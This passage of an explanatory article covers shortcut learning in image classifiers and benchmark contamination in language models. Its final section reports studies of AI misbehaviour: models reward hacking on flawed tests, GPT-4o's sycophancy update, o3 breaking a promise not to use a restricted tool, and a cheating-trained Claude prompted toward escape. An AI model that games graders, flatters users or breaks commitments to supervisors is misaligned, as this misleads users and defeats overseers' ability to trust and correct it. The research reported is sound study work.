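Minimising the loss in the worse of the two countries would not achieve the same thing, because any mixture of the two has a matching background in 80% to 90% of pictures, so the background still helps predict the label. Group DRO avoids this problem on Waterbirds because its groups are combinations of label and background, and in some mixtures of these groups label and background are uncorrelated.

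Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM often fails at its goal of avoiding spurious features. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, core features that behave the same everywhere, and d spurious features whose link to the label varies between environments. For linear models, IRM finds the best classifier based on core features alone if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on spurious features, and there is a classifier that uses only spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best one based on core features.

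A second spurious cue in the pictures from Spain and Kenya shows how this can happen. Suppose fences tend to appear with cows, and match the animal in 90% of Spanish pictures and 80% of Kenyan ones, the reverse of the rates for grass and independently of it. A model could count how many of the two cues point to "cow". For a picture of a cow, the count is two with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, zero with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and one in the other 26% of cases. These figures are the same in both countries, so the count passes IRM's test although neither cue would pass alone. Pictures from a third country might expose the problem, but photographs contain far more incidental features than a developer has environments to train on.

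For nonlinear models the result is worse. A model can score almost perfectly on the approximate version of IRM and behave like the intended classifier in the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in any environment that is different enough. If the spurious correlations reverse in such an environment, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such a model exists. Training might not find it, but a developer can't rely on the objective to rule it out, even with more pictures from the same environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several methods meant to improve on IRM.

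### Retraining only the last layer

The networks that Shah and colleagues tested for simplicity bias ignored the complex features in their answers. That left open whether the networks had failed to compute those features or had computed them and given them little weight. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy called deep feature reweighting, which works only if the features are there. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then assembles a smaller dataset with equal numbers from every group, preferably from images the network has not seen. The developer then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the balanced data:

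minimise over w: average loss of w·φ(x) on the balanced set

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers compute for image x. In the two-feature example, this would change the weight for shape from 0.1 to 1 and the weight for background from 0.3 to 0.

The last layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers supply. If retraining only the last layer greatly improves worst-group accuracy, the network must already have encoded the core feature but given it too little weight. In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, retraining the last layer on a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data did about as well as group DRO.

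The rarest group limits the size of the balanced set. With eight examples of cows on sand and four groups in all, the set can hold only 32 images.

Other methods try to use fewer group labels. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) lists many of them. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, assuming that these come mostly from rare groups. A variant of last-layer retraining that uses no group labels performed nearly as well as the original. But many of these methods still need a small labelled set for choosing settings, which Ye and colleagues consider a serious barrier to using them.

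### Adding the missing examples

A developer can also collect or create pictures that break the correlation. A broad collection from the web does this haphazardly, while repainting ImageNet in random styles broke the link between texture and label. But a model trained without one misleading cue can still rely on another, such as the crude outline of a Siamese cat.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same digit in two colours or the same face edited to look male and female. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. At each step, the method first adjusts the network to give the two images in a pair similar internal representations, while keeping images from different classes apart. It then takes an ordinary training step, which it shortens if the network still classifies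 the two images differently in too many pairs. Because each pair of digits shows that colour doesn't affect the label, the method can be used even if colour predicts the label throughout the training data.

Somebody still has to know which cue to edit. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, remove that requirement with counterfactual knowledge distillation. A generative model alters a training picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, such as a human expert, then decides whether the true category has changed. Suppose a classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because a watermark has become bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the edited picture is added to the training set with the label "not smiling". After many such corrections, the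 developer retrains the classifier.

The teacher needs to recognise a smile but doesn't need to suspect watermarks. The method works only if the generator produces realistic pictures and the teacher can judge them, which is easier for faces than for tissue samples.

### DomainBed

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who introduced IRM, released a benchmark called DomainBed in 2020. It compares methods by training models on several environments and testing them in a new one. When every method received equal tuning, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, and Delzer and Bender note that reported improvements are often sensitive to such choices. They describe the results of later independent benchmarks as mixed.

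The proofs by Rosenfeld and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, at least for IRM and related methods. The benchmarks may instead be at fault because, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued, they leave the spurious correlations intact. That could explain why a good method wouldn't stand out, but it isn't evidence that any of the methods are good.

The large gains on Waterbirds don't contradict DomainBed's result, because the methods received different information. The Waterbirds gains came with group labels indicating whether each bird is standing on land or water, which is much more informative than knowing which environment a picture came from. DomainBed's result also doesn't cover newer methods. According to Delzer and Bender, the standard benchmark suites did not yet include counterfactual knowledge distillation.

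### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five methods on nine image datasets. Eight had only 1,000 images for training and validation combined, including just eight training images and two validation images from the rarest group. The ninth contained 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size is a misleading clue to its stage of growth.

Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use group labels to estimate how a network represents the spurious cue, for instance by taking the difference between the network's average representations of images with and without the cue. P-ClArC then removes that component from every image's representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

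Averaging the published results over the nine datasets gives these figures, where mean group accuracy is the average of a model's accuracies on the four groups:

| Method | Added information | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Group labels | 75.2% | 47.9% |
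| RR-ClArC | Group labels | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Teacher's verdicts | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The best-performing method is the one that Delzer and Bender had helped to develop, and the conditions suited it. Its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which the other methods didn't use. The teacher also evaluated four edited images for every original, or about 4,000 evaluations for a dataset of 1,000 images, whereas labelling the groups by hand would have taken 1,000 labels. A method that needs no group labels therefore may not save an expert any work.

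The study acknowledges that the older methods were also at a disadvantage. Group DRO had to correct an already biased network instead of training one from the start. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so there was little error to correct. On the follicles, where last-layer retraining had 93 images from each group, it raised mean group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the winning method's 83.9%.

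A developer with hundreds of labelled examples from the rarest group should probably try last-layer retraining first, because it is quick and has worked well under those conditions. For a developer with only a handful, generated counterexamples look more promising, if an expert can judge them. But they are unreliable, and on one version of the Camelyon17 tissue images they lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% while leaving mean group accuracy at 75.4%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because they couldn't tell whether the edited tissue looked right.

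Group labels are hard to produce automatically. Sorting heat maps with SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and the researchers mostly had to draw the clusters by hand. With these labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than no correction.

Choosing the settings is just as difficult. If a rare group has only two validation images, a model that is right on half of that group has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will turn up models that do so by chance. Ordinary validation accuracy doesn't help either. One uncorrected model scored 97.5% on validation images but 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size.

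Each dataset had only one designated spurious cue. With two labels and k yes-or-no cues, there are 2^(k+1) groups, so five cues make 64 groups, many of them probably empty. Bender and colleagues report that their method scales to several cues because it can generate edits that change different features. Ye and colleagues warned in a 2024 survey that correcting one cue may also push a model towards another that nobody has labelled. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of that survey, still describes machine-learning models as sensitive to spurious correlations.

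### What it costs to ignore a cue

The 2024 survey calls the trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy "irreconcilable" and asks whether removing spurious correlations is always a good strategy. Grass does help to identify a cow, and in the cow and camel example, ignoring the background lowers in-distribution accuracy by ten points. Any training method loses accuracy if it must ignore a cue that carries information the core feature lacks. But if the core feature is sufficient, as in the two-feature example, ignoring the background does not lower accuracy.

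The Waterbirds results fall between these extremes. Group DRO with a heavy penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 24.6 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7. Adding the group-size term raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.9. Many developers would accept the first trade-off, but the second makes sense only if they expect rare combinations to become much more common or if errors on them are especially serious.

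P-ClArC can also harm performance on categories that never had a problem, because it removes a cue for every category at once, even if the cue is a shortcut for one and legitimate evidence for another. For example, a classifier shouldn't use snow to identify wolves, but it needs snow as a cue if it also has to recognise ski slopes.

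## Language models and tests they may have seen

An image classifier usually learns from a known collection of pictures, so researchers can identify its training distribution and test it on a different one. Large language models learn from so much of the public web that hardly any subject is entirely new to them, and outsiders often can't tell whether a particular question is new. Anyone who calls a test of a language model "out-of-distribution" therefore has to say how the test differs from the training data. For example, the questions might be newer than the training data, or might look like old questions but have different answers.

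### Three explanations of a right answer

Suppose a model correctly answers the question "Tom has 4 boxes with 6 apples in each. How many apples does he have?" The model may have memorised the answer, 24. It may be using a surface pattern, such as multiplying the two numbers whenever the word "each" appears. Or it may be able to work out what such a question describes, which would also help it answer other questions.

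A tester can separate these explanations by changing the question. If Tom has 7 boxes with 5 apples in each, the memorised answer is wrong but multiplying still works. If the question is how many apples go in each box when Tom divides 24 equally among 4 boxes, multiplying gives 96 instead of 6.

| What the model relies on | Original question | New numbers | Same cue, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
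| Memorised answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Surface pattern | Right | Right | Wrong |
| General ability | Right | Right | Right |

Real models probably rely on all three to varying degrees, so testers measure how much accuracy falls after each kind of change. As in the smudged digits example, the altered questions must be no harder than the originals.

### Judging two sentences by reading one

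Natural language inference was a popular test of language understanding in the 2010s. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed premises to online workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

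In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Doing the task properly requires the premise, so the classifier should have got about a third of the answers right. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on the part of MultiNLI with the same kinds of text as the training data.

The workers had left clues because they used the same shortcuts to write their sentences. To contradict a premise, they often added a word such as "not" or "nobody". To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was doing it to provide for her family. The word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs. Some clues may have come from the researchers' instructions, where the sample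 entailed sentence mentioned "animals" and "outdoors". Both words became signs of entailment in SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the one-sentence classifier had answered them correctly. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the questions the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The model clearly benefited from the clues, but 72.7% is still far above guessing, so it must also have used something the classifier missed.

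Deleting the easy questions doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also guess the labels from one sentence in datasets that language models had written.

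### The HANS test

A model can read both sentences and still use a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set designed to detect three such shortcuts.

| Heuristic | What it assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
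| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

These rules work well on ordinary data. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies.

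HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best, BERT, had already learned from a huge amount of other text and scored 84.1% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were nearly always right when the heuristics were right, but when the heuristics were wrong they mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

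HANS is somewhat hard for people too. Online workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the workers did equally well on both halves of the test, so difficulty alone does not explain why the models failed on only one.

The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT now did very well on HANS, but its MultiNLI accuracy only changed from 84.1% to 84.4%, so scores on the ordinary test were nearly the same for a model that relied on the heuristics and one that had mostly stopped using them.

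The added data only partly fixed the problem. When it left out examples in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis, BERT got 0% of those examples right. It had probably been trained on so many passive premises with the opposite label that it treated the passive as a cue for that label.

### New arithmetic questions

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best language models scored over 95% on it, but the test questions were on the web and could have been in the models' training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues therefore paid people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

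The researchers tried to make the new problems as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. These checks make it unlikely that a drop in accuracy on the new set comes from harder questions, which largely explained the drop on ImageNetV2.

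The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. With 1,205 problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about four points, so a small gap for a single model could be due to chance, but a consistent gap across a family is better evidence of a real drop.

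Memorisation explains part of the gap. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K questions tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but this probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in accuracy loss between models (r² = 0.36). Models contaminated with test questions could still do arithmetic. For example, Phi-2's accuracy dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems.

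The leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

GSM1k was a good test for memorised answers, but its problems follow the style of GSM8K so closely that any surface pattern that works on the old problems probably works on the new ones too.

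### Altered arithmetic questions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. For a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

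| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The researchers, most of them at Apple, took these results as evidence that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data. Both parts of that evidence are now in doubt.

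The drops in the middle column are mostly small, and the original score for each model comes from only 100 questions. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original one, but they treated the original as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov used the study as an example of weak statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, and argued for a test that allows for error in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not significant under such a test.

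Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, which looks more convincing than any single drop. But they all answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to have easy numbers, nearly every model would drop. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions did contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They retested 20 open models, allowing for some templates being harder than others, and found a significant change in only 8. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in half of those. Poor arithmetic is a real weakness, but it's different from having memorised a question or being unable to reason. (A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model has no weakness, especially with so few templates.)

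The drops in the last column are far too large to be chance, but the added clauses may not have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 irrelevant. Accuracy on the questions with those clauses fell by at most two points, which could be chance.

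According to the post, the original findings no longer describe the best models. But its results suggest that the test may have been at fault from the start, because GPT-4o was in the original study and its drop also disappeared once the ambiguous clauses were removed. A reader might reasonably wonder, for example, why a question mentions small kiwis at all.

However, the filter may remove the questions that expose the weakness, because a clause that confuses language models may also confuse the language model checking it, which would then label the clause ambiguous. Opus, as a second checker, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and accuracy still did not fall significantly. Human checkers would provide better evidence.

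### The car wash

In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but R&D World reports that 42 of 53 models tested by the company Opper recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes a sample reply that allowed for driving only if the user had trouble walking.

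*BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint of this kind. It attributes the errors to models following the pattern that people usually walk short distances, even though the models have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. It may recommend driving because the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option. To distinguish the two, a tester can ask about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. If the model still recommends driving, its first answer wasn't based on the need to bring the car.

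Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" for a trip to a car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the need for the car decided the answer, the models would prefer driving at every distance, but their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the answers towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh always recommended driving, apparently because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

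An earlier version of the paper became known for finding that distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The revised version no longer relies on this ratio, which came from replacing words in the question and seeing how the answer changed. A different replacement gave a range of 1.2 to 19.

Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the constraint, for example by changing a couch to a lamp. According to R&D World, IBM had argued that the problem with the car-wash question was partly ambiguous intent. These pairs largely avoid such ambiguity because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five human raters agreed.

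| | Right when the constraint applies | Right when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. All ten models in the study did far better than that, so they were responding to the constraint much of the time. Li and colleagues write that it "nudges decisions rather than governing them", which fits the seven open models in the distance experiment but seems too strong for DeepSeek V4 Pro. (The human scores are a little flattering, because the same ratings decided which questions to keep.)

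But the models still had the original weakness. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Asking them to think step by step made almost no difference across the 100 pairs.

The study used models available in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out, so it can't show how those would do. The original question would no longer be a good test because it is widely posted online and they may have memorised the answer, so the gift-card version would be more informative.

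### Medical exams and clinical notes

Medical exams have a standard format and many published practice questions, so a high score could come from any of the three sources. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark built from health records, case reports and conversations between patients and doctors. Top models that score about 92 on medical exams reached 44.8% on BRIDGE.

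The gap is a good reason not to treat an exam score as an estimate of accuracy on clinical records. But it doesn't show what caused it, because the two tests differ in almost everything, and BRIDGE may simply be harder. To show that a model relied on the exam format, a researcher would have to present the same medical problem as both an exam question and a clinical record.

Other results suggest that much of the ability does carry over. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two products made for doctors. Gemini scored highest on US licensing-exam questions, at 97.4%. On open-ended conversations about realistic cases, GPT led with 88.0%, while the specialised products scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did better on questions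 from practising doctors. They therefore kept their exam lead in less familiar formats, although the order among the three changed.

### Problems with no published answer

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets new problems every year. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, according to R&D World. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on that year's problems.

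A model can't have memorised the answer to an Olympiad problem published only after its training ended, but it could have learned from decades of earlier Olympiad problems, as human contestants do. A perfect score on new problems therefore rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but the model may still depend on the problems being of a familiar kind.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, each solved 46. Each model attempted the full set only once, so a difference of three problems could be due to chance.

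Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so answers could have leaked. But a leak can't explain all of Astra's success. Several of its answers seemed wrong until the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors, which a model copying a leaked solution would have repeated.

The models did rely on memory for formulas. Many of the problems require formulas from particular papers, and Astra and Opus could usually reproduce these without looking them up. Knowing the literature is part of being a physicist, so this is only a weakness if the model uses formulas where they don't apply. One problem resembles a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime but concerns a four-dimensional one. Astra adapted the five-dimensional formulas correctly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, an open model, used them unchanged and got the problem wrong.

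All 50 problems were well defined and had answers that a program could check. Chandra and colleagues say that most required known techniques rather than great originality. A model could do well on them and still struggle with a vague question that nobody has yet turned into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues also say, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when they get stuck.

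*PHYRD* (2026) tests more directly whether a model depends on a known solution. In 43 of its problems, the researchers changed an object or a condition from a published physics paper. The model has to check which of the paper's results still hold and derive new ones where they don't. The original solution then acts as a misleading cue, like the word "each" in the question about Tom's apples.

Solving problems that nobody had solved before is the best evidence that a model's ability extends beyond its training data. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. No solution existed to memorise, and many mathematicians had already tried the familiar methods. But a list of successes doesn't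 give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

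## Models that learn what their grader rewards

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the score the reward. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to imitate people's ratings, or a program that checks the answer.

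Hans learned to watch von Osten's head because doing so earned him carrots. A language model can likewise learn what its grader responds to instead of what the developer wanted.

### Two strategies with the same reward

Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass ten tests. A program that solves the problem passes them all, but so does one that just returns the ten expected outputs from a stored list. Both earn the full reward, so it doesn't favour the program that solves the problem.

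If some tests are faulty, training favours passing the tests over doing the tasks as intended. Say a model can solve 70 out of 100 tasks, and 10 of the other 30 have faulty tests that it can pass without solving the task. It earns 70 rewards if it always does the task as intended and 80 if it does whatever passes. The same ten-point gain would appear on new tasks from the same source, and a developer could easily mistake it for greater ability.

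Exploiting a faulty check is called reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how often current models did it in 25 scenarios designed by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Several other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, had rates of at least 10%.

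### CoinRun

A simple video game gives the clearest example of the two strategies leading to different behavior. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to measure how well an agent, meaning a model that acts in an environment, performs on levels that weren't in its training data. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting obstacles. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want and set some aside for testing.

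The held-out levels also have the coin at the far right, so an agent can score well on them whether it has learned to get the coin or to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else earned a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

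When a classifier's shortcut stops working, the classifier gives wrong answers. The CoinRun agent could still jump and dodge as well as before on the new levels, but it went to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over but its goal did not. A tester who recorded only how far the agent got would have missed the failure.

More varied training solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the levels. Agents trained on a larger share of these levels missed the coin less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

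### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to adjust its answers to match what the user seems to believe. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, traces it to training that rewards the answers people are most likely to give a thumbs-up. People often like to hear that they are right. When they are right, the truthful answer is also the agreeable one, so the ratings don't distinguish a model that tells the truth from one that agrees with the user.

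A tester can check whether a model has learned to answer correctly or to agree with the user by asking the same question twice and changing only the opinion the user expresses. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. The researchers also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so a reward based on people's ratings can favour sycophancy.

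In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A trial before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, but it measured users' approval, which the model had learned to win, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that something was off.

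### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does what it expects the grader to reward, as long as those two goals agree. To tell the models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed their graders preferred (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They measured reward-seeking by how strongly a model's behaviour depended on those beliefs.

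The researchers taught the models the grader's preference through further training on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They did not state it in the prompt because a capable model may then suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

One set of documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of processing a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer the longer for-loop. A second set reversed the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, asked both copies to write code, and calculated

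grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second

If the shares were 70% and 30%, the gap would be 40 points. If the documents had an effect only because they mentioned comprehensions, both shares would rise and the gap would stay near zero. The first copy was also unlikely to be using comprehensions to please users, since its documents described users who disliked comprehensions.

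The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests and three choices of style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the documents set the grader against the user or against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less. The later versions were therefore more sensitive to graders in particular, although the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

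The method also worked for a more serious choice. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The accompanying paper, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

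| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the later version keep its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. They did not teach it to break promises, because it already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of them.

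Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had been trained to please. Another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

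The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it does count against treating reward-seeking as an automatic result of reinforcement learning.

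Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model may never cheat if it expects graders to penalise cheating. The low cheating rates on Gray Swan's benchmark are encouraging, but we can infer little from them about why the models didn't cheat.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat readily, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, much as the ordinary model did. The researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt about grading and making a grader visible.

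### Why varied training may not help

Moving the coin away from the wall fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior, and pictures that break a correlation can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Reward-seeking is harder to remove by changing the training data, because the grader determines the reward in every environment. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns a high reward however many environments the developer adds.

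More varied training might even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

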